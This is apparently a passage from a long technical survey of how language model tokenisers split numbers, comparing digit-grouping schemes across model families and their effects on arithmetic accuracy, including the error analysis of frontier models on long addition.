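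*TokSuite* (2025) also compares models that differ only in their tokenisers (14 models, according to Meister), and its tests include basic arithmetic. It mainly measures how much accuracy drops when a question appears in another language or format, so a model that is equally poor at arithmetic in every format can score well. The tokenisers come from existing models and differ in much more than how they split numbers.

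The evidence for single-digit tokens in models trained from scratch therefore still comes mainly from the earlier experiments. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) cites *Number Cookbook* to support the claim that controlled experiments favour single-digit tokens.

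## Regrouping digits in models already trained

Changing only how a trained model's tokeniser splits numbers is cheaper than training a new model for each tokeniser. Two studies did this with 8-billion-parameter Llama models, which normally group digits from the left. Grouping digits from the right (R2L) made these models better at adding long numbers without further training. Larger changes to trained models, such as a switch to single digits, have worked much less well.

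Singh and Strouse had to add commas to numbers to regroup their digits. With Llama, anyone can download the model and its tokeniser, then edit the splitting rule to regroup digits without adding separators.

### One extra rule

Hugging Face inserted a step before Llama 3's existing pre-tokenisation rule. The new step uses the pattern `\d{1,3}(?=(\d{3})*\b)`, which matches one to three digits only if the digits after them form complete groups of three.

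The number 8492079913 shows how this works:

1. The software starts at the first digit and tries 849. Seven digits remain, which is two groups of three and one digit over, so the match fails.
2. It tries 84. Eight digits remain, and the match fails again.
3. It tries 8. Nine digits remain, which is exactly three groups, so 8 becomes the first piece.
4. It continues from the 4 and tries 492. Six digits remain, so 492 becomes the next piece, followed by 079 and 913.

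The result is 8|492|079|913. The `\b` marks the end of the number. Without it, because `(\d{3})*` also matches zero groups, the pattern would match 849 first and again split the digits into left-to-right (L2R) chunks.

Llama 3's own rule then leaves each piece whole, and BPE turns it into a single token. The vocabulary already contains these tokens, so the model needs no new embeddings. The token count is also the same whether a number's digits are grouped from the left or from the right.

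The pattern misses some numbers. In 1234kg, a letter directly follows the last digit and `\b` does not match there, so the new step finds no match and Llama 3's own rule splits the number into 123|4. The pattern also groups the digits after a decimal point from the right, which breaks the alignment that L2R grouping gives to decimals.

The rule applies only to the model's input. Llama 3 predicts its answer token by token, so it can write 1110 as either 111|0 or 1|110. Hugging Face reported that after a few solved examples with R2L answers, the model wrote its own answers in perfect R2L chunks.

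### The effect on Llama 3

Hugging Face tested the rule on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a version Meta trained further to follow instructions. Averaged over all number lengths tested, addition accuracy rose from 69.9% to 79.1%, which means about 30% fewer errors.

There was no significant difference for subtraction, multiplication or division. For subtraction, one reason may be that the answer's L2R chunks are misaligned with the operands' chunks less often than in addition. If two random numbers of the same length are scaled to lie between 1 and 10, their difference has fewer digits than they do when they are less than 1 apart, which has a probability of 17/81, or about 21%. Their sum has an extra digit about 60% of the time.

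The gain in addition varied with the number of digits, in a cycle of three. It appeared in sums with a final carry, whose answers are one digit longer than the addends. (The post defines these as sums with an extra token, but it reports results for them at every length, so "token" presumably means "digit" here.) The table shows the cycle, with spaces between tokens.

| Digits in each addend | L2R tokens | R2L tokens | Better direction |
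|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 765 432 + 654 321 = 141 975 3 | 765 432 + 654 321 = 1 419 753 | L2R, slightly |
| 7 | 765 432 1 + 654 321 0 = 141 975 31 | 7 654 321 + 6 543 210 = 14 197 531 | R2L |
| 8 | 765 432 10 + 654 321 09 = 141 975 319 | 76 543 210 + 65 432 109 = 141 975 319 | R2L, by the most |

If alignment were the only factor, all three rows should show a gain, because a final carry always misaligns L2R chunks. But with six digits, the new rule regroups only the answers in the solved examples. Llama 3 had learned to write numbers in L2R chunks, which may have outweighed the benefit of alignment. The rule helped most with eight digits, where it regroups only the addends.

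When the number of digits is a multiple of three and there is no final carry, both directions give the same tokens, and the scores were identical.

A footnote in the post illustrates the difference with 999 + 111 = 1110 but swaps the labels for the two directions. L2R grouping actually gives 111|0, and R2L grouping gives 1|110.

### Single digits without retraining

Hugging Face also tried giving Llama 3 numbers as single digits, but accuracy dropped quickly once the numbers had more than a few digits. The post's explanation is that single digits differ much more from the model's training data than R2L chunks do.

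Ordinary text supports this explanation. Thousands separators split numbers into R2L chunks, so these chunks are common in the training data. Long runs of single-digit tokens are much rarer, because the model's tokeniser produces them only when other characters separate the digits. Splitting a ten-digit number into single digits also produces ten tokens instead of four, so the model has to track more positions.

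Single-digit tokens gave the best results in models trained from scratch, but a model benefits from them only if it has learned to add with them. For a model already trained with three-digit tokens, a smaller change than splitting numbers into single digits works better.

### Adding ten-digit numbers

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng and colleagues found a much larger gain. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to solve 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers and to reply with only the result. Accuracy was 36.5% with the usual L2R chunks and 70.2% with R2L chunks.

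One of their problems, 8492079913 + 4877278482 = 13369358395, shows why sums of this length are hard with L2R grouping. The table sets out the addition chunk by chunk.

| L2R grouping | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8492079913 | 849 | 207 | 991 | 3 |
| 4877278482 | 487 | 727 | 848 | 2 |
| Sum of each column after carries | 1336 | 935 | 839 | 5 |
| Tokens of the answer | 133 | 693 | 583 | 95 |

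The first column gives 1336, but the first token of the answer holds only 133. The 6 moves to the second token, which becomes 693 and leaves out the 5 of 935. That 5 moves to the third token, which becomes 583 and leaves out the 9 of 839. The 9 joins the final 5 to make the last token, 95. Every token of the answer after the first combines digits from two columns.

| R2L grouping | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
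|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8492079913 | 8 | 492 | 079 | 913 |
| 4877278482 | 4 | 877 | 278 | 482 |
| Sum of each column after carries | 13 | 369 | 358 | 395 |
| Tokens of the answer | 13 | 369 | 358 | 395 |

With R2L grouping, the column sums are the tokens of the answer. Ten digits is also a convenient length for this grouping because the first token of each addend holds a single digit, so the first column adds up to at most 19, which fits in one token. With nine-digit addends, a final carry would give the answer a fourth token, one more than each addend has.

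By a rough estimate, misalignment could explain most of the gain. If half the problems were additions and the numbers were uniformly random, about 41% of the answers had a different length from the numbers in the question. L2R grouping misaligns all of these answers with the numbers in the question. If Llama solved none of these problems with L2R chunks and 70% with R2L chunks, they would account for about 29 of the 33.7 points.

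This estimate assumes that the model also wrote its answers in R2L chunks, which is uncertain. In their other tests, Zheng and colleagues found that models consistently wrote text in its usual tokens even after reading it in unusual ones. If Llama did the same here, the chunks in its answers did not line up with those in the regrouped addends, and the gain must have come from something else, such as the question being easier to read.

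The smaller average gain in Hugging Face's test is consistent with this result because the average covers many lengths, including some where regrouping changes few tokens or none.

### Instruction-tuned and base models

Both studies used instruction-tuned models. This may matter, because base models, which have had only general training on text, perform poorly with some unfamiliar splits.

Zheng and colleagues measured this on 20 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They split the questions either randomly into smaller tokens than usual or into single characters. The table shows the average percentage of its normal score that each model kept.

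| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 73.1 | 62.0 |

On the word problems in GSM8K, Llama's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 66.0% when every character was its own token. The model could evidently still process most of the numbers as single digits, but the numbers in GSM8K are short. The drop doesn't isolate the effect of splitting numbers, because the words were split into characters too.

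The base versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 could not write coherent text after a question split into single-character tokens. Fewer than a third of the words they wrote were among the 10,000 most common English words. The models gained this ability when developers fine-tuned them on example requests and responses.

To find out which part of this training mattered, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model, Llama 3.2 1B, in several ways. With the usual format, about 79% of the words the model wrote were common ones. Without the markers that separate a request from its response, 7% were.

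Base models could still process the unusual tokens. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B could both repeat a word given in single characters more than 90% of the time, but neither could reliably distinguish such a word from a misspelled one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions process the text as if it were full of spelling mistakes. A base model continues in the same style, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to reply in normal text whatever the request looks like.

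These experiments split words into single characters, so they don't show that base models fail with regrouped digits. A base model may handle R2L chunks better than words split this way, since its training data included such chunks in numbers written with commas. Hugging Face and Zheng et al. ran their arithmetic tests only on instruction-tuned models.

The losses on ordinary questions are a reason to apply the R2L rule only to arithmetic. The rule changes how every number of more than three digits is split, unless its length is a multiple of three, and this includes years. Llama 3 learned about 2019 mostly from the tokens 201|9, but the R2L rule would split the year into 2|019.

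### Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on single digits

Further training might help a model adapt to unfamiliar number tokens. Yang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B for 800 steps on a mix of numerical tasks, including arithmetic, comparison and conversion between number formats. One version kept Llama's own tokeniser, and another received every number as single digits. They trained both with LoRA, which leaves the model's original parameters unchanged.

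The table gives the percentage of correct answers in addition. The number of digits is that of the longer addend.

| Version | Whole numbers, 1–4 digits | 5–8 digits | 9–14 digits | Decimals, 1–4 digits | 5–8 digits | 9–14 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95 | 38 | 6 | 90 | 47 | 10 |
| Fine-tuned, own tokeniser | 95 | 65 | 12 | 96 | 71 | 27 |
| Fine-tuned, single digits | 93 | 59 | 5 | 33 | 30 | 6 |

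In tests by Yang and colleagues, the single-digit version solved 59% of sums with five- to eight-digit whole numbers, compared with 38% for the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 65%, so changing the tokeniser brought no benefit of its own. With decimals, the change seriously reduced accuracy. Yang and colleagues conclude that none of their modified versions outperformed ordinary fine-tuning or the original model, which is slightly too negative for whole numbers.

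Writing the digits in reverse order lowered accuracy further. With both changes, accuracy on the shortest whole numbers fell to 40%. Reversed digits often help models trained from scratch, but Llama 3.1 had already been trained on numbers in the normal order. Yang and colleagues suggest that such changes disrupt what a model has already learned.

The experiment tests only a short period of fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 had learned arithmetic with three-digit tokens throughout pretraining, and 800 steps may be too few to replace what it learned. Training all the model's parameters for longer might give a different result. The published comparison also doesn't include R2L chunks, so it doesn't contradict the gains from regrouping.

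### Distillation, number encodings and bytes

*Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared three more ambitious alternatives with a standard BPE tokeniser:

- **Cross-tokeniser distillation** trains a model with a new tokeniser to imitate the predictions of a model with the old one. The study used it to control how digits are chunked.
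- **Special number encodings** represent numbers with a dedicated token instead of ordinary digit tokens.
- **Byte-level models** process text as bytes. Each digit is one byte, so these models in effect use single digits.

The study tested arithmetic on its own and within other problems, and measured general language ability. None of the three alternatives gave a better combination of arithmetic and language ability than BPE.

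A method that improved arithmetic could still fail this test if it made the model worse at language. The result also isn't evidence in favour of irregular number chunks, since many BPE tokenisers, including Llama 3's, split numbers into regular chunks.

Special encodings have done better in small models trained from scratch, as the BitTokens of Kreitner and colleagues did.

Dutulescu and colleagues tested a less radical encoding that keeps the ordinary digits and puts one extra token in front of each number. A small network computes this token's embedding from the number, so the model receives information about the number's size before reading the digits. When the model writes a number, it has to predict the embedding because the value isn't known yet.

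The models all had GPT-2's architecture, used single-digit tokens, and were trained on about 22 million problems with numbers of up to seven digits. The extra token raised average accuracy from 68.7% to 72.4%. Most of the benefit came from harder operations. Accuracy rose from 24.5% to 36.7% in multiplication and from 46.4% to 64.6% in division with fractions as answers, but only from 66.0% to 68.2% in addition.

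The same study tested NumeroLogic, an older method in which the model writes how many digits a number has before writing the number. It scored highest on multiplication, at 54.5%, but its average across operations was 63.3%, lower than the unmodified model's.

Dutulescu and colleagues' method roughly doubles the compute needed for training, and they did not try it on large pretrained models. Other proposals have no results yet. For example, Chetverina (2026), in *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, suggests marking each group of three digits with its size, so that 1234567 becomes 1m|234k|567, but leaves all testing to future work.

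### Why the results differ

The successful experiments made only small changes. R2L grouping leaves the model's parameters unchanged and uses tokens it was already trained on, in an arrangement common in its training data from numbers written with commas. Splitting numbers into single digits produces much longer token sequences, and a special encoding requires the model to learn a new kind of token. A change that departs further from pretraining probably takes more training before any advantage appears.

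The studies also measured different things. R2L grouping helped with long addition, but Hugging Face found no significant gain in the other operations. A test that averages many kinds of arithmetic would therefore show a smaller benefit, even with the same gain in addition. The ICML study was stricter because it also required good language ability. Regrouping digits in the input largely avoids harming that ability, because a user can apply the rule to sums and leave other text alone.

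Differences between models may matter too. Yang and colleagues appear to have started from the base version of Llama 3.1, while the two successful studies used instruction-tuned models. But fine-tuning on arithmetic should teach a base model to give normal answers, so this difference is unlikely to be the main cause.

A direct test would be to fine-tune copies of the same Llama model on L2R chunks, R2L chunks and single digits, each for the same amount of training. If R2L chunks did best early in training and single digits caught up later, the size of the change from the original tokenisation would be a good explanation for the early gap. If single digits stayed behind even after long training, the original tokeniser would have a more lasting effect on how the model does arithmetic.

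## Which scheme each model family uses now, and how that is known

Current model families whose number scheme is known split numbers either into single digits, as Gemini 2.5, Gemma and Qwen do, or into chunks of up to three digits, as GPT-5, Llama 3 and recent Claude models do. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* found that only about 10% of the 120 papers it examined reported how their models split numbers, while 69% compared models with different schemes without mentioning the difference.

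### Model families and their schemes

Developers of open models publish the tokeniser with the model, so anyone can inspect it. Anthropic and Google keep the current tokenisers of Claude and Gemini private but offer services that count the tokens in a text. Bie and colleagues used these services to study Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) did the same for five other Claude models.

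The evidence for some model families is incomplete. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) reports that Llama 4, Mistral 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 cut text with a pattern before BPE, but that doesn't show how many digits the pattern allows. For xAI's Grok, the evidence is a reader's comment on the LessWrong forum post *A new class of glitch tokens*. The reader had looked at a third-party tool's prediction of Grok's tokens.

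In the table, an asterisk marks a change from the family's previous scheme. "Unconfirmed" means the evidence doesn't settle how the model splits numbers.

| Model | Number scheme | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-3 | Irregular chunks | Published tokeniser, examined in *Integer tokenization is insane* |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4* | Three-digit, L2R | OpenAI's published pattern |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | Three-digit, L2R | Published tokeniser, described by Bie and colleagues |
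| gpt-oss | Three-digit, probably L2R | Dutulescu and colleagues |
| Llama 1, Llama 2 | Single digits | Meta's technical reports |
| Llama 3* | Three-digit, L2R | Published tokeniser, described in *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* |
| Llama 4 | Unconfirmed, probably three-digit | Pattern-based rule, according to *Incremental BPE Tokenization* |
| Gemma 1, 2 and 3 | Single digits | Published tokenisers, described in several studies |
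| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Unconfirmed | Buckley lists L2R chunks, but gives no test |
| Gemini 2.5 | Single digits | Token counts by Bie and colleagues |
| Claude 2.1 | Irregular chunks | Tokeniser output, examined by Singh and Strouse |
| Claude 3 to Opus 4.6* | Three-digit, probably R2L | Output test by Buckley and later token counts |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Three-digit, direction unconfirmed | Token counts by Desyatirikov |
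| Qwen 2, 2.5 and 3 | Single digits | *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* and Desyatirikov |
| Mistral 7B | Single digits | *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* |
| Mistral 3 | Unconfirmed | Pattern-based rule, according to *Incremental BPE Tokenization* |
| Phi-2 | Irregular chunks | *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff* |
| Phi-3.5* | Single digits | *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* |
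| DeepSeek-V2 | Single digits | Hugging Face |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Unconfirmed | Pattern-based rule, according to *Incremental BPE Tokenization* |
| OLMo 1 | Irregular chunks | Singh and Strouse |
| OLMo 2 | Unconfirmed, with multi-digit tokens | *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* |
| ChatGLM | Single digits | Token labels listed by Liu and Low |
| Later GLM models, Kimi | Unconfirmed | None |
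| Grok | Probably single digits | Comment on *A new class of glitch tokens* |

A family name alone is therefore not enough to identify the scheme. Microsoft's Phi models, for example, moved from irregular chunks to single digits.

Dutulescu and colleagues report that gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, has a token for every number of one to three digits, which is consistent with grouping digits from either the left or the right. Its vocabulary has 199,998 entries, almost as many as the 200,019 that a University of New Mexico page gives for GPT-5's tokeniser. The two tokenisers probably share most of their design, including left-to-right grouping.

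### Checking an open model

An open model usually comes with a `tokenizer.json` file, which contains its pre-tokenisation rule and vocabulary. Programs can read these files in bulk. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026), a study of how tokenisers treat the scripts of different languages, classified the rules of 3,479 model repositories by downloading only the first 512 kilobytes of each file.

A model's pre-tokenisation rule does not always show how it splits numbers. Gemma 3 splits them into single digits, and Code Llama almost certainly does too, because its vocabulary is only 16 entries larger than that of Llama 2, which uses single digits. Yet *Incremental BPE Tokenization* lists only a rule about spaces for Gemma 3 and no pre-tokenisation rule for Code Llama.

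A tokeniser can split numbers into single digits without a rule about digits if its vocabulary contains no multi-digit tokens, as with SentencePiece's `split_digits` option. A tokeniser may also learn only shorter number tokens than its pattern allows, so inferring the scheme from the pattern alone can lead to mistakes.

Running the tokeniser on sample numbers is safer. A five-digit number shows whether the short group comes first or last, but an irregular tokeniser could match either pattern by chance, so the test should also include many three-digit numbers. If any of them splits in two, the tokeniser is irregular.

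### Counting tokens in a closed model

A token-counting service returns a total for a whole message, including tokens the service adds around the text. Experimenters therefore add digits to a text and record how much the total grows. A number with *d* digits adds *d* tokens under single-digit splitting and *d*/3, rounded up, under three-digit chunking.

Bie and colleagues found the first pattern in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the second in Claude Opus 4.1. The models' addition errors also recur at intervals that fit these chunk sizes.

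In September 2026, Desyatirikov appended the first digit of a 40-digit number to the text "I ate", then the first two digits, and so on up to all 40. With both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, the token count rose at digits 1, 4, 7 and every third digit after that, for a total of 14 number tokens. By November, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had given the same result.

A test like this needs more than one number. GPT-2 splits numbers irregularly, yet nearly all four-digit numbers take two tokens, as they would with regular three-digit chunks. Three-digit numbers are a better test, because many take two tokens in GPT-2 but all would take one with regular chunks. A long number also helps, because irregular chunks would make the token count rise at uneven intervals as digits are added. Desyatirikov got the same even steps with several long numbers, which makes irregular splitting very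 unlikely.

Anthropic describes its token counts as estimates, according to Desyatirikov. *The African Language Tax* (2026), which compares how many tokens different languages need, left Claude and Gemini out of its main study because their counting services don't show the vocabulary or how a text is split.

### Gemini and Gemma

A second piece of evidence supports the counts for Gemini 2.5. As Bie and colleagues point out, Google states in its technical report on Gemma 3 that the model uses the same tokeniser as Gemini 2. Gemma 3's tokeniser is public and splits numbers into single digits. This doesn't prove that Google kept the tokeniser for Gemini 2.5, but the counts are what one would expect if it did.

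Gemini 1.5 Pro's scheme is less certain. Buckley lists it among the models that split numbers into chunks from left to right. Either that was wrong, or Google changed Gemini's scheme between versions 1.5 and 2. Google's first Gemma models, released the same year, split numbers into single digits. Buckley describes a tokeniser test only for Claude.

### Why counts don't show the grouping direction

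Left-to-right and right-to-left grouping always produce the same number of tokens. The table shows this for a number that grows by one digit at a time.

| Digits so far | L2R | R2L | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | 123 | 123 | 1 |
| 1234 | 123\|4 | 1\|234 | 2 |
| 12345 | 123\|45 | 12\|345 | 2 |
| 123456 | 123\|456 | 123\|456 | 2 |
| 1234567 | 123\|456\|7 | 1\|234\|567 | 3 |

The token count rises by one at the fourth digit under both L2R and R2L grouping, so this rise alone can't show which one a tokenizer uses. Under L2R grouping, the fourth digit starts a new token, while under R2L grouping, it joins the last chunk and the first digit becomes a token by itself.

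Comparing the token counts of separate pieces doesn't show where a number is split either. If two pieces of text take as many tokens separately as they do together, there may be a token boundary between them. Meister used this property, among others, to approximate Claude's pre-tokenisation rule. But 1234 takes two tokens, and 1 and 234, 12 and 34, and 123 and 4 all take one token each, so the test fits all three splits.

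Token counts can't show whether a tokenizer groups digits L2R or R2L if its vocabulary has all 1,110 number tokens, because a number takes the same number of tokens either way. If some three-digit strings had no token of their own, counts could show the direction, because L2R and R2L grouping produce different chunks and a number would take an extra token whenever one of its chunks was such a string.

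### Which way does Claude group digits?

Anthropic's early tokeniser is available online. Its pattern allows digit runs of any length, according to *Anthropic Never Released Their Tokenizer. Here's What We Found Testing the Alternatives* (Schoemaker, 2026). This agrees with Singh and Strouse's finding that Claude 2.1 splits numbers irregularly.

Anthropic did not release a tokeniser for Claude 3, which came out in March 2024. In April, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, talked about Claude's arithmetic on a podcast, which prompted people outside the company to investigate. Buckley then reported in a guest post, *Right to Left Integer Tokenization*, that Claude 3 groups digits from the right.

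Buckley's evidence came from the model's output. Anthropic's software lets a user limit how many tokens Claude may write. Buckley asked Claude to copy "1000" and nothing else, and raised the limit one token at a time:

| Limit | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 token | Nothing |
| 2 tokens | 1 |
| 3 tokens | 1000 |

The first token was invisible, the second was 1 and the third was 000. Left-to-right grouping would have produced 100 as the first visible output.

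Rando and Tramèr, in *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer*, had found another way to see token boundaries. Anthropic's software sent Claude's answer over the network in small pieces as the model wrote it. Rando and Tramèr asked Claude to repeat "asdfasdfasdf" and compared the pieces with its output when limited to one token ("as") and two tokens ("asdf"). The pieces appeared to be single tokens, so anyone could split a text into tokens by asking Claude to repeat it and recording the pieces.

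Buckley also measured Claude's accuracy at adding numbers written in plain digits. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation, solved 99% of problems with seven- to nine-digit addends and 94.3% of those with 18 to 20 digits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved all of them. Both models did better than GPT-4o at both lengths. R2L grouping could explain the higher accuracy, but so could differences in training, so the results are weak evidence about the tokeniser. Hugging Face still described Claude's R2L grouping as a rumour.

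The output test is stronger evidence, but Buckley's post gives the result for only one number, and an irregular tokeniser could also split 1000 into 1|000. The later token counts make an irregular tokeniser unlikely. *ctok*, an unofficial program that reproduces Claude's token counts offline, uses one set of tokens for all models from Claude 3 to Opus 4.6. That range includes Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5, whose counts fit regular three-digit chunks. If the whole range shares a tokeniser, 1|000 must come from R2L grouping.

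This conclusion also assumes that Claude writes numbers in the same chunks that its tokeniser produces from input text. Zheng and colleagues found that models normally do, and Buckley's request contained no solved examples that could have led Claude to split the numbers differently.

It is not known whether newer Claude models group digits from the left or the right. Anthropic changed the tokeniser with Opus 4.7. Willison's *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* reports that the same text took 7,335 tokens with Opus 4.7 and 5,039 with Opus 4.6. Digits still come in threes, as shown by the identical token counts for digits from Haiku 4.5, which has the older tokeniser, and Fable 5.1, which has the newer one.

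Desyatirikov interprets those counts as chunks starting from the first digit, while *ctok* displays 12345 as 12|345, which groups from the last digit. Neither grouping is based on direct evidence of the boundaries. According to its documentation, *ctok* shows one possible split, and the choice doesn't affect the count. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* approximates Claude's rule with groups of one to three digits, which also leaves the direction open.

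Repeating Buckley's test with 12345 could settle the question. If the first visible output is 12, the model groups digits from the right, and if it is 123, from the left. The test may be harder with Fable 5.1, because users can't turn off its extended thinking, and the text it writes before its answer could use up the token limit. But Desyatirikov saw no sign of thinking tokens in the usage figures at the lowest effort setting, so the test might still work there.

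### Spaces and other extra tokens

The space before a number often has its own token, which can make a number seem to split when it doesn't. With Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1, adding " 333" to "I ate" raises the token count by two, one for the space and one for 333. Adding " 3" also raises the count by two, so the extra token doesn't come from the digits.

Claude's tokeniser also gives the space after a number its own token. " 3333 pears" takes one more token than " 3333pears". After a word, the space becomes part of the next word's token. Qwen 2.5, by contrast, keeps the space before a number separate but joins the space after a number to the next word.

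Phi-3.5 produces the same extra space token as Mistral 7B, according to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, while Llama 3 produces none.

The invisible token in Buckley's test may be something similar. Buckley found that "7" took two tokens and "7a" took three, but "a7" took only two, so the extra token appeared when the text began with a digit. In Desyatirikov's counts, adding "3" directly after the last letter of "I ate" likewise added one token. An experimenter who didn't expect an invisible token might think that Claude splits "7" into two tokens.

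Comparing total token counts between models can also mislead. In *ctok*, "hello, world" takes ten tokens with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, but the text itself accounts for three of them with Opus 4.6 and four with Opus 4.8. The rest come from the message around it. A space at the end of the text adds one token with Haiku 4.5 and none with Fable 5.1. Measuring how the count grows within one model as digits are added, with the text before and after them unchanged, avoids these problems.

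## Errors of frontier models on long addition

The leading models of 2025 still made many mistakes when they added long numbers without running code. In *AI-rithmetic*, published in February 2026, Bie and colleagues gave six models sums of up to 100 digits and found that most wrong answers were misalignment errors or close carry errors. In a misalignment error, the answer fits a sum in which one addend is shifted sideways by one or more places. In a close carry error, a digit is wrong by one because of a borderline carry. Misalignment errors varied with the way each model's tokeniser groups digits, but models with single-digit tokens made more of them overall.

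### How the test worked

Bie and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of n-digit numbers for each n from 1 to 100, so each model received 10,000 problems. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They tried several other wordings, but none gave significantly better accuracy.

Among the models tested, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 split numbers into three-digit chunks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B split them into single digits. For Claude and Gemini, this is inferred from token counts. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with a tool for running code.

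The grading was lenient. The software removed commas from each response and picked out the string of digits closest to the correct sum, so a response that gave the right sum followed by a wrong one counted as correct.

The accuracy of all six models fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most already had a noticeable error rate at 20 digits. Models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with the code tool, usually by writing a short Python script, but it still made errors when it skipped the tool or miscopied its result.

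The two addends in every problem had the same number of digits, so their tokens lined up by place value whichever scheme the model used. Mismatched chunk boundaries between the addends therefore can't have caused the misalignment errors in this test.

### Misalignment errors

Bie and colleagues detected misalignment errors by calculating the sum with one addend shifted by up to ten places in either direction. They counted a wrong answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched one of these shifted sums. The table shows some of the shifted sums for 555555 + 123456, which equals 679011.

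| Shift | Shifted sum | A misaligned answer begins with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 place | 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006 | 567900 |
| 2 places | 55555500 + 123456 = 55678956 | 556789 |
| 1 place, other direction | 555555 + 1234560 = 1790115 | 179011 |
| 2 places, other direction | 555555 + 12345600 = 12901155 | 129011 |

The test compares only the first six digits of the answer, because a model that has made one error tends to make more. With 20 possible shifts and about a million possible six-digit beginnings, a random answer would match about 0.002% of the time.

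Large shifts are weaker evidence. If the second addend moves seven or more places to the right, the shifted sum usually begins with the first six digits of the first addend, so an answer that started by copying that addend and then went wrong would also match. Bie and colleagues excluded only answers that repeated an addend exactly. This ambiguity probably has little effect on the overall result, since shifts of one or three places were the most common in five of the six models.

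### Close carry errors

A carry is close if the column that might produce it adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry from the column to its right. The test looks at the first wrong digit from the left. The error is a close carry error in either of these cases:

- The digit is too large by one, and the next column to the right adds up to 9.
- The digit is too small by one, and the next column to the right adds up to 10.

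For example, in 247 + 352 = 599, the tens column adds up to 9 and produces no carry, so an answer that begins with 6 contains a close carry error. In 248 + 352 = 600, the carry from the units brings the tens column to 10, which produces another carry, so an answer that begins with 5 also contains a close carry error. The digits after the first wrong one don't affect the classification.

When random numbers are added, about one column in five sums to 9 or 10. Errors were much more common next to these columns than next to others.

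### How many errors the two types explain

The table gives the share of each model's wrong answers that fit either type.

| Model | Number tokens | Misalignment or close carry (% of errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Three-digit | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o | Three-digit | 77.5 |
| GPT-5 | Three-digit | 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Single-digit | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Single-digit | 60.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Single-digit | 55.6 |

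Most of Claude's errors were close carry errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignment errors. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes had thousands of digits.

The two main types of error overlap very little. Across all models, 8,081 answers passed only the misalignment test, 9,347 passed only the close carry test and 543 passed both. On problems with 40 to 80 digits, answers with a close carry error usually differed from the correct sum in only a few digits, while misaligned answers differed in many.

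These tests describe what a wrong answer looks like, not how the model produced it. They would also miss some known errors. For example, the fourth-digit error that Singh and Strouse found in GPT-3.5 would usually fit neither type, because the wrong digit was often off by more than one.

### Signs of the tokeniser in misalignment errors

Three results connect misalignment errors with the way models split numbers.

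GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the addends' length was a multiple of three, and the pattern was clearest for long numbers. The number of tokens can't explain this, because numbers with 40, 41 and 42 digits all take 14 tokens. Only the length of the last token differs, from one digit in a 40-digit number to two in a 41-digit number and three in a 42-digit number.

Bie and colleagues then measured how strongly each model's rate of misalignment errors repeated at regular intervals of length. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a series of values into repeating components. All three models with three-digit chunks had a clear peak at an interval of three digits, while the three models with single-digit tokens had none.

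GPT-4o and Claude usually misaligned the addends by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one. In both groups, this is the length of one full token, as if the model had matched a token in one addend with the token next to the correct one in the other. In all models except GPT-5, the second addend nearly always shifted right relative to the first. Bie and colleagues suggest that this is because people usually write the longer number first when adding numbers of different lengths.

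Length mismatch caused most of GPT-3.5's errors in Singh and Strouse's test, but it can't explain the cycle of three in GPT-5's errors, because such mismatches are equally common at 40, 41 and 42 digits.

The short last token is a more likely cause. When the length is a multiple of three, left-to-right (L2R) grouping splits the addends where thousands separators would go, and GPT-5 may have learned more from numbers split this way. Claude Opus 4.1 probably groups digits from the right, which puts the short token first. Its peak at three in the Fourier analysis suggests that tokens of mixed length can cause errors at either end of a number. But the analysis shows how strong the cycle is, not which lengths are easiest for Claude.

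### Evidence in favour of longer tokens

The models that split numbers into single digits tended to make more misalignment errors overall than the models that use three-digit chunks. Bie and colleagues therefore suggest that longer tokens may reduce misalignment, and that mixing tokens of different lengths may cancel part of this benefit.

One possible reason is that longer tokens leave fewer positions to match. The Pythia experiments of Zhou, Wang and colleagues are consistent with this, since models with three-digit tokens could handle slightly longer numbers before a number took up more tokens than any they had seen in training.

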